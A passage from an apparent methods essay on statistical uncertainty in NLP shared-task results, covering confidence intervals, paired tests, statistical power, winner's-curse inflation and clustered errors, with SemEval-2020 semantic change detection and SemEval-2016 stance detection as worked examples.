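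The choice of interval formula hardly matters at accuracies like these, but it matters more as systems improve. If a system's true accuracy is 90% and the test has 31 words, the usual 95% interval contains the true value in only 82% of samples, compared with 97% for the Wilson interval.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same problem across a wide range of simulated tests of language models. The central limit theorem (CLT) states that the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. The usual formula takes its figure of 1.96 from that distribution, so it is safe only when there are enough results. The researchers drew true accuracies at random, simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals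 contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, made by repeatedly resampling the test's own questions, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every test size.

The main simulation somewhat favoured the Bayesian method, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The Wilson interval does not need a prior.

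Spearman correlation, the measure for Subtask 2, needs a different formula, because it isn't an average over words and can't exceed 1. The standard approach is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which its errors are roughly normal:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3)

Phan-Tat and colleagues work through the case of a correlation of .5 on 37 words. Here z is .549, with a standard error of .171, so its interval runs from .213 to .885, which converts back to correlations of .21 to .71. The formula was designed for ordinary correlations between normally distributed measurements, and rank correlations vary slightly more. A common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + r²/2), which widens the interval to .19 to .72.

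The winner of Subtask 2, UG_Student_Intern, scored .422 on the English words, with a corrected interval of .10 to .66. Averaging over languages reduces the uncertainty. If the errors in the four languages are independent, the winning average of .527 has a margin of about .13. The next five teams, with averages from .518 down to .427, were all within that margin.

### Which words the interval covers

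A confidence interval describes what would happen over repeated random samples from some population, but the organisers did not draw the 156 words at random. They picked changed words from dictionaries, matched them with stable ones, and dropped those that were too hard to annotate. Phan-Tat and colleagues refer to a "larger population of possible target words" without defining it. The most defensible reading is that it means the words the same procedure could have selected.

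That population is much narrower than the vocabulary of a language. UWB's interval of 46% to 76% therefore applies only to other words chosen in the same way. Accuracy on words taken at random from an English dictionary could be well outside the interval, and no formula based on these 37 words can show by how much.

UWB answered correctly for 108 of the 156 test words, and there is no uncertainty in that score as a description of who won. But anyone who concludes that UWB's method is better at detecting semantic change is making a claim about other words, and they should accept at least as much uncertainty as the interval shows.

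The coin-toss model is also only an approximation. Because the organisers matched words by frequency, a system that relied entirely on frequency would tend to give both words in a pair the same answer and get exactly one right. Its score would therefore stay closer to 50% than the formula predicts. By contrast, the usual intervals are too narrow when many items come from a few shared sources. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found this for mathematics and programming tests. None of these intervals allow for mistakes in the gold labels.

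### Comparing two systems word by word

The intervals around two systems' scores can overlap even when one system is clearly better. Systems tend to make errors on the same words, and a paired comparison removes the effect of this shared difficulty by using only the words that one system got right and the other got wrong.

McNemar's exact test is the standard paired comparison for right-or-wrong answers. Let b be the number of words that only system A got right, and c the number that only system B got right. If the systems are equally good, each of these b + c words is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. If c is the smaller number,

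p = 2 × P(at most c heads in b + c tosses)

Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below .05. Suppose system A alone is right on five words and system B alone on none. Then p = 2 × (½)⁵ = .0625, which is not significant. With six words, p is .031. So a lead of fewer than six words cannot be significant, whatever the size of the test. Six words are a tiny fraction of a test with several thousand items, but they are 16 percentage points on the English list and 19 on the Swedish list.

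Six words is also the minimum lead, and A will usually need a larger one because each system gets some words right that the other gets wrong. If B alone is right on five words, A alone has to be right on at least 15, which is a lead of ten words, or 27 points on the English list.

Over the whole test, UWB got 108 words right and the runner-up, Life-Language, got 107. A lead of one word always gives a p-value of 1. Bowyer and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian comparison, drawing repeatedly from each system's beta distribution and counting how often the first system's draw is higher. Here, this gives a 55% probability that UWB's true accuracy was higher.

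A more important comparison is with the count baseline, a simple system that the organisers supplied to all participants. It counts which words occur near each target in the two periods and measures how far the counts differ. It got 96 of the 156 words right, 12 fewer than UWB. Whether that lead is significant depends on how many words the two systems classified differently: p is .043 if they differed on 30 words and .0501 if they differed on 32.

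The organisers did not report how many words UWB and the count baseline disagreed on, but a minimum can be calculated from each system's precision (the share of the words it labelled as changed that really had changed) and recall (the share of the changed words that it found). UWB must have labelled 18 English words as changed and the baseline only one, so they disagreed on at least 17. The minimum is 15 in German, 7 in Latin and 5 in Swedish, or 44 in all. In the case most favourable to UWB, it was right on 28 of these 44 words and the baseline on 16, which gives p = .096. UWB's lead over the baseline therefore cannot have been significant.

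The Bayesian comparison still gives a 92% probability that UWB's true accuracy was higher than the baseline's. This is modest evidence of an advantage, given that UWB was the best of 33 teams and the baseline came with the instructions. Seven of the 12 extra words were Latin, where the gold labels are least reliable.

Always answering "no change" gets 89 words right, and here the published figures allow an exact test of UWB against that baseline. The two disagree on the 71 words UWB labelled as changed, of which UWB got 45 right and 26 wrong (p ≈ .03). But most of UWB's lead again comes from Latin, where 26 of the 40 words had changed and "no change" was a poor guess. In the three modern languages, UWB labelled 53 words as changed and got 29 right and 24 wrong (p = .58).

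In Swedish, where only 8 of the 31 words had changed, always answering "no change" scored .742. Only one of the 21 teams in the organisers' results table, called Random, did better, by one word. In English, the top team in the table, NLPCR, got 27 words right, compared with 21 for "no change". The two sets of answers differ only on the 18 words NLPCR labelled as changed. NLPCR was right about 12 of them, so even this six-word lead gives a p-value of .24.

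McNemar's test doesn't work for Spearman correlations, which are computed over a whole list of words, not for each word. One alternative is the paired bootstrap, which draws a new list of words from the test with replacement, scores both systems on it, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference between their scores varies. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses it on tests of 150, 180 and 198 questions to compare language models before and after additional training, with 20,000 resamples for each comparison. Where fewer than ten answers changed, it uses an exact test instead, because the bootstrap has too few changes to resample. With few exceptions, the intervals for the effect of training include zero.

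### What a small test can miss, and what it exaggerates

If the difference between two systems is not statistically significant, the systems may be equally good, or the test may have been too small to separate them. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson et al., 2020) brought statistical power to wide attention in NLP. Its example compares two dialogue systems, with 65% of all people preferring system B. An experiment with 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but one with 25 people will find it only about 30% of the time.

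Even a significant result from the small experiment is misleading. With 25 people, a preference is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose the same system, so every significant result in favour of B overstates the true figure of 65%. With 100 people, 61 are enough, so a significant result can be close to 65% or even below it. Statisticians call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error. A Type S (sign) error is a significant result in the wrong direction. If researchers publish only significant results, and many of their tests are small, the published differences will be too large on average.

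The same applies to the word lists in SemEval-2020 Task 1. Suppose system A is right and system B wrong on 20% of words, and the reverse holds on 10%, so that A's true accuracy is 10 points higher. McNemar's exact test would detect this difference about one time in eight with 37 words, and a little more than half the time with all 156. A lead on 37 words must be at least 16 points to be significant, so any study that found A significantly better would overstate the true difference by more than half.

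Card and colleagues estimated how large an improvement various well-known test sets could detect with 80% power, including those in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests on which many groups were then competing. The smallest GLUE test set, WNLI, has 147 items, nearly as many as the number of target words in SemEval-2020 Task 1. For each item, a system must decide whether a sentence follows from a text after an ambiguous pronoun is replaced with a name or noun. On WNLI, the smallest detectable gain over the best system of the time was 5.26 points, while the papers that claimed a new record reported an average gain of 1.72 points over their baselines.

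The best system scored 94.5%, which leaves about eight errors. A gain of 5.26 points would mean correcting nearly all of them, while 1.72 points is two or three items. High accuracy makes small improvements easier to detect in principle, because good systems agree on most items, but it also leaves little room for improvement.

Larger test sets had the same problem. MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same, has 1,725 items and could detect gains of 1.62 points or more, but the average claimed gain was .63. For SST-2, a sentiment test with 1,821 items, the figures were 1.02 and .57. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they examined came from adequately powered comparisons, and that about 51% would have been significant.

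Those estimates rely on a statistical model of how often systems agree, because the researchers had item-by-item answers for only ten systems. They also describe the systems of May 2020. But the relation between the size of a test and the smallest difference it can detect has not changed, and a more recent study measured it directly.

Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied the practice of testing language models on a small part of a large benchmark to save time. They checked whether two models ranked in the same order on the small part as on the whole. For models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 exam-style questions, no method they tested for choosing ten questions gave the right order more than 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 500 questions, even choosing at random gave the right order more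 than 90% of the time.

Models of the same size often have similar scores, which makes them hard to rank. Among models with 8 billion parameters, 51% of comparisons on 25 questions had less than an 80% chance of matching the order on the full benchmark. Yauney and colleagues found that telling fairly similar models apart often took as many as 250 questions.

These results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't carry over exactly to semantic change. The study could also check each small test against thousands of further questions from the same source, whereas there is no larger set of labelled words to check the 156 against.

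### Why the best of 33 teams looks better than it is

The comparisons so far have involved two systems, but a leaderboard ranks many. The top team ranks first partly because its system is good and partly because the test words happened to suit it.

If all 33 teams in Subtask 1 had the same true accuracy, .62, and made their errors independently, the standard error of each score on 156 words would be about .039. The highest of 33 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the best team would score about .62 + 2.1 × .039, or .70, on average. UWB won with .687, which is about what we would expect even if no team were better than any other.

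The errors were not actually independent. Most of the leading systems represented words in similar ways, and all worked from the same texts, so they probably failed on many of the same words. An unlucky choice of test words then lowers every team's score without separating the teams much. If the correlation between any two teams' scores were .5, the expected best score would fall from .70 to about .68. If all the teams gave identical answers, it would be .62.

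The rules, however, tended to inflate scores, because each team could make up to ten submissions and only its best counted. If a team made ten independent submissions, each with a true accuracy of .62, the expected score of its best would be .68. With 186 independent submissions, the total in the competition, the expected best score would be about .73. A single team's submissions are usually variants of one system, so the real effect must have been smaller, but each extra submission still raised the chance of a high score by luck.

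*UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1* (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020) reports all eight of the winning team's main submissions to Subtask 1. Their average accuracies ranged from .572 to .687, with a mean of .640. The best ranked first among the 186 submissions and the worst 65th.

UWB's method builds a map of word meanings for each period, then converts one map into the coordinates of the other to measure how far each word has moved. The winning submission converted the later map to fit the earlier one. An otherwise identical submission did the reverse and scored .663, which would have placed UWB third. The winning version got four more words right in Latin and one more in each of English and Swedish, but three fewer in German. It is hard to see why the direction of the conversion should matter in this way, and a net difference of three words could easily be due to chance.

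Some of the teams must really have been better than others. The scores of the 21 teams in the organisers' table had a standard deviation of .052, compared with about .040 expected from luck alone if the teams had equal ability and made independent errors. Shared errors would make the spread due to luck smaller still. The table can separate the top teams from the bottom ones with some confidence, but it can't separate neighbours. The 15 best submissions, which came from four teams, scored between .659 and .687, a range of about four words.

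In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck inflates the top scores on current language model leaderboards. They call this inflation the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. They repeatedly draw a smaller random set of tasks from the benchmark, find the model that scores highest on that set, and measure how far its score there exceeds its score on the full benchmark. They then scale the average excess to the size of the full test. Because all the models are scored on the same tasks in each draw, the method accounts for the errors they share.

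Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation of the top score ranged from .09 to 3.86 points, and in seven it was more than one point. The two largest corrections were for the benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On a test of following instructions, the correction lowered the leader's score from 86.8% to 82.9%, and 19 of the 81 models could not be distinguished from the top. SWE-bench Verified, a larger set of 500 programming tasks, also had an estimated inflation of .9 points, which is larger than seven of the 13 increases in its record score during 2025.

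Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and off by .73 points after it. They acknowledge that the correction can leave some inflation or remove too much when the true differences between models are about as large as the noise, as is usual at the top of a small shared task. Applying the correction to SemEval-2020 Task 1 would require every team's answer for every word. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many.

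### Other measures, other winners

The order of the teams also depended on the measure. The organisers chose accuracy because they expected about half of the words to have changed. When this turned out not to be so in every language, they also published F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives no credit for correctly labelling stable words. Among the 21 listed teams, Jiaxin & Jinan came first on F1 and UWB third. Life-Language fell from second to seventh, and RPI-Trust from fourth to sixteenth. A baseline that used only changes in word frequency came last on accuracy but beat 17 of the 21 teams on F1, because it labelled 149 of the 156 words as changed and so missed almost none of those that had.

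F1 scores on a few dozen words are at least as uncertain as accuracies. The usual margin of error doesn't apply to them, because F1 is not an average over words. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval based on the numbers of correct and incorrect answers of each kind, since bootstrap intervals for F1 were again too narrow in their simulations. For UWB's English F1 score of .588, the Bayesian method gives a 95% interval of about .38 to .75.

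The low correlation between the two subtasks' rankings, .22, is uncertain. If the organisers calculated it over all 33 teams, the 95% interval runs from −.14 to .53. Luck in either ranking pulls the correlation towards zero. If errors are independent, luck accounts for about 59% of the variation in the listed teams' scores in Subtask 1 and 23% in Subtask 2, where scores were much further apart. Correcting for this raises the correlation to about .4, so luck alone probably doesn't explain why it was so low.

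Two of UWB's submissions suggest another reason. They used the same maps of word meanings and ranked the words identically, so both scored .469 on Subtask 2. They differed only in how they decided which words had changed. The winning submission labelled a word as changed if it had moved further than the average target word, and had an accuracy of .687. The other counted how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours on the map were the same in both periods, and its accuracy was .607. A choice that had no effect on Subtask 2 could therefore move a team many places in Subtask 1.

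Even a perfect ranking of words by graded change would not have solved Subtask 1. After the competition, Pražák and colleagues labelled a word as changed if its gold score for graded change was above a threshold. They used the gold labels to choose the best threshold for each language, but average accuracy was still 87.6%, since words such as *Eintagsfliege* have a high graded score but count as stable.

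## If a test has thousands of texts but only five targets, how large is it?

In SemEval-2020 Task 1, each word needed only one answer, so the test was obviously small. Other shared tasks have a thousand or more test items that all concern a few targets. The number of items is the right measure of such a test's size when the claim is about those targets, but the test may provide less evidence about new targets than a list of 156 words would.

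### Five targets and 1,249 tweets

*SemEval-2016 Task 6* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known example, a competition on stance detection. Systems had to decide whether a tweet's writer was in favour of a target, against it, or neither. The main part, Task A, had five targets: atheism, "Climate Change is a Real Concern", the feminist movement, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. The organisers supplied 2,914 labelled tweets for training and tested systems on another 1,249, with between 169 and 295 per target. The score was the average of the F1 scores for "favour" and "against".

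Nineteen teams took part, and the winner, MITRE, scored 67.82 with a neural network first trained on a very large collection of unlabelled tweets. The organisers' simple baseline scored higher than every team, at 68.98. For each target, they trained a separate support vector machine (SVM), a standard classification method, on short sequences of words and characters.

An even simpler baseline gave the same answer for every tweet about a target, "favour" for climate change and "against" for the other four. It scored 65.22, better than 14 of the 19 teams. The official score pooled all the tweets, so a system could do well just by predicting the most common stance on each target. When each target was scored separately, this baseline scored only 37 to 42.

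Averaging the five targets' separate scores changes the winner. The team pkudblab, officially second, comes first with 58.6, and MITRE drops from first to third with 56.0. MITRE beat pkudblab on only one target, the feminist movement. These averages are fragile too, because only 11 of the climate tweets were against the target, and half of the climate score depends on how well a system identified them.

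### How much another tweet adds

Tweets about the same target share words, arguments and news events. One test tweet mentioned Benghazi, the site of a 2012 attack for which Clinton's critics blamed her. A system that has learned this connection will get many of the Clinton tweets right that a system without it gets wrong, but how well either does on those tweets is weak evidence of how it would do on gun control.

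Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect. Suppose a test has k targets with m texts each, n texts in all. The scores on two texts have a correlation of r if the texts share a target, and 0 otherwise. If all the texts were independent, the average score would have a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single text's score. But each text is correlated with m − 1 others, which raises the variance to

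Var(average) = (σ²/n) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

The factor 1 + (m − 1)r is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent texts that would measure the average equally well:

effective size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The stance task has 1,249 tweets about five targets, so m is about 250. If r is .05, the design effect is 1 + 248.8 × .05 = 13.4, and the effective size is 1,249/13.4, or about 93. As m grows, the effective size approaches k/r, which is 5/.05 = 100. Adding more tweets about the same five targets would therefore raise the effective size by at most about seven.

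| Assumed r | Design effect | Effective size of 1,249 tweets | Limit for five targets | Largest margin of error for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,249 | none | 2.8 points |
| .01 | 3.5 | 358 | 500 | 5.2 points |
| .05 | 13.4 | 93 | 100 | 10.2 points |
| .10 | 25.9 | 48 | 50 | 14.1 points |
| .20 | 50.8 | 25 | 25 | 19.8 points |
| 1 | 249.8 | 5 | 5 | 43.8 points |

The value of .05 is only an assumption. Though small, it means that for a system that is right 70% of the time, true accuracy varies across targets with a standard deviation of about 10 points. The formula also treats the targets as a random sample, but the organisers chose targets that were well known in the United States and had plenty of tweets on each side.

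*Will-They-Won't-They* (Conforti, Berndt and colleagues, 2020) presented a much larger stance dataset, WT–WT, with 51,284 expert-labelled tweets. Its targets are five company mergers, so with an r of .05 its effective size is 99.8, seven more than the SemEval test's. With the same r, 500 tweets spread evenly over 50 targets would have an effective size of 345.

### Language materials as a sample

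Psychologists faced this problem long before NLP researchers did, and Herbert H. Clark of Stanford University named it in 1973 in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Suppose researchers time 50 people reading ten nouns and ten verbs, and find that people read the nouns faster. The usual statistical test at the time showed whether other people would probably read these nouns faster than these verbs. It didn't show whether the same would hold for other nouns and verbs, because a few unusual words might have caused the difference. Testing 500 people would make the difference more statistically significant, but the test would still cover only the same 20 words.

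Clark argued that researchers who want to draw conclusions about nouns in general must treat the nouns they test as a sample, just as they treat their participants. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that researchers have little choice but to sample, since there are far too many possible words and sentences to test them all.

Clark's remedy combines two test statistics. F₁ treats the participants as a sample, and F₂ treats the words as one:

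min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 8 and F₂ is 6, each is significant on its own in an experiment of this size, where the threshold is a little over 4. But min F′ is only 3.4, which is too low to support a claim about new people and new words together. Forster and Dickinson simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* and found that, in extreme cases, F₁ or F₂ alone gave false positives at least ten times as often as it should have. They also found that min F′ is too conservative when words differ little from one another.

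A shared task differs from Clark's experiments in that every system judges the same texts. Wells and Windschitl explain why this matters in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999). If one man and one woman ask hundreds of passers-by for directions, and the man gets more help, the cause may be his sex or anything else about him. The study has a functional sample size of one per group, however many passers-by they ask. But if all the participants judge the same face under different instructions, the choice of face can't explain a difference in judgments between the instructions, though other faces might give a different result.

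A target's difficulty alone doesn't favour one system, since all the systems are tested on it. But with only five targets, it is uncertain whether one system's lead over another would carry over to new targets.

### Standard errors that allow for shared targets

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that does not need an assumed value of r. A cluster is a group of related items, such as the tweets about one target. If SE is the usual standard error, sᵢ the score on item i and s̄ the average score, then

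SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

The sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster, counted in both orders. A product is positive when a system does better than average on both items or worse than average on both. If this happens often, the standard error grows.

Miller calculated the usual and clustered standard errors for language models on three tests. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, which reduces its effective size to about 1,000 questions. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage. If the clusters within each test were equal in size, these ratios would correspond to values of r of about .5, .3 and .1. Questions about one passage probably have more in common than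 tweets about one topic, so r may well be lower for stance, but .05 is not an extreme assumption.

*evalci* (2026), a software library that performs these calculations, still describes the usual standard errors as the ones that researchers typically report.

All of these are standard errors for one system's score. To compare systems A and B, researchers should subtract B's score from A's on each text and apply the formula to the differences. The relevant r is then the correlation between the differences on two texts about the same target. It can be close to zero even if each system's accuracy varies widely across targets, because subtraction cancels the difficulty that both systems share. But it can be large if A is better on some targets and B on others, which an r estimated from either system's scores alone would not reflect. For example, MITRE was 10.8 points ahead of pkudblab on the feminist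 movement and 11.1 points behind on climate change.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when there are few clusters. Miller's examples have at least 250 clusters. With one cluster, the formula for differences gives a standard error of exactly zero because the deviations from the average cancel out. With five, the standard error will usually be too small.

A safer method is to calculate one difference per target and treat the five differences as the data. On average, pkudblab was 2.5 points ahead of MITRE, with a 95% interval from 7.6 points behind to 12.7 points ahead. Because the sample is so small, the interval uses the t distribution, which replaces the usual 1.96 with 2.78. A simpler method is to count the targets on which each system did better, but as with five words in McNemar's test, even a win on all five would give a p-value of .0625.

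### When five targets are enough

A fixed set of targets is fine if the claim is only about those targets. Mohammad and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know what people think of its own product. Such a company doesn't need a system that also works on abortion. The same is true when the set includes every target of its kind, such as every party in a parliament. In these cases the texts are the sample, so adding texts makes the result more precise. It is also fair to train a system on the targets it will be used on.

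Task A is therefore a reasonable test of whether a system can recognise support for Clinton or for legal abortion on Twitter, but only for the period the tweets cover. The organisers trained systems on the earliest 70% of the tweets and tested them on the latest 30%, and the share of climate tweets in favour rose from 54% in the training data to 73% in the test data. The competition was called "Detecting Stance in Tweets", but showing that a system can detect stance in tweets generally would require evidence from other targets.

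### Systems that ignore the target

A system that detects stance should need to know the target. Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, tested this with two versions of the language model BERT, one that read the tweet and the target and one that read only the tweet. On the SemEval-2016 data, the version with the target got 73.8% of tweets right, and the version without it got 70.8%. Always giving the most common answer would have got 57.2%.

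With only five possible targets, a tweet often makes its target obvious, so a system may recognize a tweet about Clinton without being given the target. This makes the result less damning, but it still means that the test can hardly distinguish a system that relates a text to a target from one that has learned what supporters and opponents of the five targets tend to write.

On WT–WT, Kaushal and colleagues trained BERT on three healthcare mergers and tested it on a fourth, for each of the four in turn. The average F1 score was .720 whether or not the model was given the target, close to the .736 of human experts. Words such as "approves" and "blocks" indicated the correct label whichever companies were involved. So a system can do well on a new target without using it, provided that the target resembles those in the training data. On an entertainment merger, the same systems' scores fell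 to .433 with the target and .347 without it.

Only 2% of the tweets in WT–WT had labels for more than one target. Kaushal and colleagues therefore built a new version in which the same tweet often has different correct answers for different targets. They paired tweets with mergers the tweets did not mention, and added a reversed form of each target, so that a tweet supporting a merger counts as opposing its reverse. BERT's average F1 score fell to .264 without the target, only slightly better than guessing, and to .510 with it. The drop without the target was inevitable, given how they built the data. The drop with the target suggests that BERT had been relying on shortcuts even when it was given the target, although some of the loss may come from the artificial reversed targets.

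Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) looked at replies to rumours, many of which are clearly denials even without the rumour. Systems given the rumour did unexpectedly badly on the replies that make no sense without it. Garg and Caragea (2024) report in *Stanceformer* that earlier BERT-like models perform similarly with and without the target. Their modified model gives more weight to the target's words, and it scored higher on three stance datasets and on another with unseen targets.

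### Testing on new targets

SemEval-2016 Task 6 also provided early evidence that stance detection transfers poorly between targets. A single SVM trained on all five targets scored 62.06, while separate SVMs for each target scored 68.98, even though each had far less training data. The organisers then tested the single SVM on Task B, which had 707 tweets about Donald Trump and no labelled training data for that target. It scored 28.43, slightly below the 29.72 for always answering "against".

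The best team on Task B, pkudblab, scored 56.28 by labelling tweets about Trump with keyword rules and training on those. This shows that a team can produce data for a new target with little effort, but not that a system can work without such data.

In *Is Stance Detection Topic-Independent and Cross-topic Generalizable?* (2021), Reuver, Verberne and colleagues trained BERT on arguments about seven topics, tested it on an eighth, and repeated this for each of the eight topics. The dataset's creators had drawn the topics at random from online lists of controversial issues. F1 scores averaged .617 and ranged from .530 for gun control to .693 for cloning. On abortion, BERT labelled 44% of the arguments in favour as arguments against, and labelled only 33% correctly. Some of the errors involved the claim that innocent people will die, which is used to argue for gun control but against the death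 penalty.

BERT's lead over an SVM varied even more, from 1.5 points on gun control to 28.4 on marijuana legalisation. Marijuana explains only part of the large average lead, although Reuver and colleagues attribute it to that topic alone. Without marijuana, the average falls from 9.7 points to 7.0. BERT was also ahead on all eight topics, which would happen less than 1% of the time if the two systems were equally good. Eight topics were therefore enough to show that BERT was better than the SVM on issues of this kind, but too few to measure how much better.

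Since then, the field has put more effort into unseen targets. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (2026) traces the change from tests like SemEval-2016 to VAST, a 2020 dataset that covers thousands of topics. One motive is that models trained and tested on the same targets can learn cues specific to those targets, as *Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (2025) points out. Another is that conventional models tend to do poorly on unseen targets, and it is often hard to get enough labelled data for each new one, according to *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025). *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) credits large language models with making methods for unseen targets much more popular, because these models can judge a target without training on labelled examples of it.

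But a test on unseen targets can still have few targets. Task B had only one, so with an r of .05 its 707 tweets have an effective size of about 20. *Stance Reasoner* (2024) tested a method for unseen targets on three Twitter datasets, including SemEval-2016 and WT–WT, with a total of 14 targets. Using a language model instead of a trained classifier doesn't increase the number of targets. The model's training data may also have included a lot of text about Clinton or abortion, so "unseen" only means that the model was given no labelled examples for those targets.

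Datasets like VAST avoid the problem by having few texts per target. With three texts each and an r of .05, the design effect is 1.1, so nearly every text counts as independent evidence. But three texts are too few to show how well a system does on any one target. A company that wants to follow opinion about its own product would learn more by testing a system on a few hundred tweets about that product.

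## Do high scores reflect the phenomenon or something that goes with it?

Testing on more targets makes a score more precise, but the score is still misleading if systems can get it without detecting the phenomenon. They can do this by tracking a confound, which is a property that varies with the phenomenon. In stance detection, for instance, models without access to the target scored almost as well as models with it. In semantic change detection, the most likely confounds are a word's frequency and its number of senses.

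### What a list of 37 words can balance

Organisers can guard against a confound by matching changed and stable words on it, but this gets harder with each added property. If they class words as high or low on each of five properties, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and a test with one changed and one stable word for each needs 64 words. The 37 English words would be enough for four properties.

Properties that nobody balances will also correlate with change to some degree by chance. In a random sample of 37 words, the Spearman correlation between change and an unrelated property falls outside ±.33 about one time in 20. Anyone who checks 20 unrelated properties should therefore expect one to look like a confound. With 1,000 words, the corresponding limit is ±.06.

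The organisers of SemEval-2020 Task 1 could match words on part of speech and frequency because they knew both before the annotation began, but they learned how many senses a word had in their texts only from the finished annotation.

### Why rare words seem to change more

For each period, many systems give each word a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the words it occurs with. They measure a word's change as the cosine distance between its two vectors, which is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Each vector is an estimate from a limited sample of text, so an unchanged word's two vectors will differ by chance, and more so if the word is rare.

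Suppose a word occurs next to "red" half the time and "blue" the other half in both periods, so the true change is zero. With one use from each period, the neighbours differ half the time, so the expected distance is .50. It falls to .27 with two uses per period and .08 with ten.

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, proved the general result. For vectors of length 1, the expected cosine distance between two independent samples of the same word equals the sum of the variances of the vector's components. If the vectors are simple counts, this distance falls as the word becomes more frequent. Under certain conditions it rises with the number of meanings, because a word with more meanings has more varied neighbours. If the word in the example had four equally common neighbours, the expected distance with two uses per period would be .57 instead of .27.

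One study tested a proposed law that frequent words change their meaning less. Its data were short extracts from English fiction of 1900 to 1999, grouped by decade. For comparison, it shuffled the extracts so that every "decade" drew equally on the whole century. Words could not change meaning between these artificial decades, so any apparent change had to be noise. The correlation between frequency and measured change was −.748 in the real data and −.747 in the shuffled data.

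A second control used 30 random samples of text from 1999 alone. The correlation was −.915 for raw counts. It weakened to −.295 when the researchers weighted the counts by how surprising each pair of words was, then strengthened to −.793 when they compressed the weighted counts into shorter vectors, as many systems do. The bias therefore depends heavily on how a system represents words.

The controls do not show that such vectors measure only noise. Average change was lower in the shuffled data than in the real data, and frequency explained less of the variation (56%, against 67% in the real data). Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that frequency probably plays a small role in semantic change.

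### What matching on frequency achieved

Dubossarsky also co-organised SemEval-2020 Task 1, whose organisers cite the 2017 study as a reason for matching words on frequency. For Latin, the stable word's frequency in each period had to be within 3% to 15% of the changed word's.

This kind of matching balances changed words against stable ones, as Subtask 1 requires, but not words that changed a lot against words that changed a little. In Subtask 2, the graded gold scores correlate with the change in a word's frequency at .39 in Latin and −.29 in English, compared with .16 and −.18 for the binary labels. In German and Swedish, the correlation for the graded scores is zero.

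Schlechtweg and colleagues found that many systems were biased towards predicting more change in meaning for rare words and for words whose frequency had changed. For a range of systems, the correlation between predictions and frequency was above .8. Systems with one vector per word were more affected than those that represent each occurrence separately, probably because the latter had learned their representations from other, larger collections of text.

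On a balanced list, this bias lowers a system's score. Ranking the words by change in frequency alone gave an average correlation of −.083 with the gold scores, so no team could have won Subtask 2 that way. But the better systems scored well despite the bias, and their scores don't measure how much it would matter on an unbalanced list.

### Words with more senses have higher change scores

The organisers did not control for the number of senses, which correlates with graded change at .72 in English, .73 in German, .31 in Latin and .75 in Swedish. Ranking the words by number of senses, without checking whether those senses had changed, would therefore have given an average score of about .63. The winning team scored .527. It scored .725 in German, almost the same as the sense count, and .412 in Latin, which was better, but its .422 in English was far lower.

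No team could have submitted this ranking, because the counts come from the same hidden groups of uses as the gold scores. This shared origin also explains part of the correlation. A word whose uses all fall into one group must have a graded change of zero, whatever happened to its meaning, while a word with several groups can score above zero by chance. If a word has two equally common senses in both periods, random samples of 100 uses per period will give it an average change score of about .05. With five equally common senses, the average is about .11. The average Swedish gold score is .16, so differences of this size can affect the ranking.

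The organisers took the sense count from whichever period had fewer senses, so gaining a sense does not by itself raise the count. Some of the correlation may still reflect a real tendency for words with many senses to change more. The labels can't separate this tendency from the effects of the procedure, because both would produce high change scores for words with many groups.

### Two ways to measure change, and how one can reward polysemy

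Systems that represent each occurrence of a word have a separate vector for every use. Researchers commonly turn these vectors into a change score in one of two ways. If Φ₁ contains the vectors from the earlier period and Φ₂ those from the later one, average pairwise distance (APD) is

APD = (1 / (|Φ₁| |Φ₂|)) Σ d(a, b), over every a in Φ₁ and b in Φ₂

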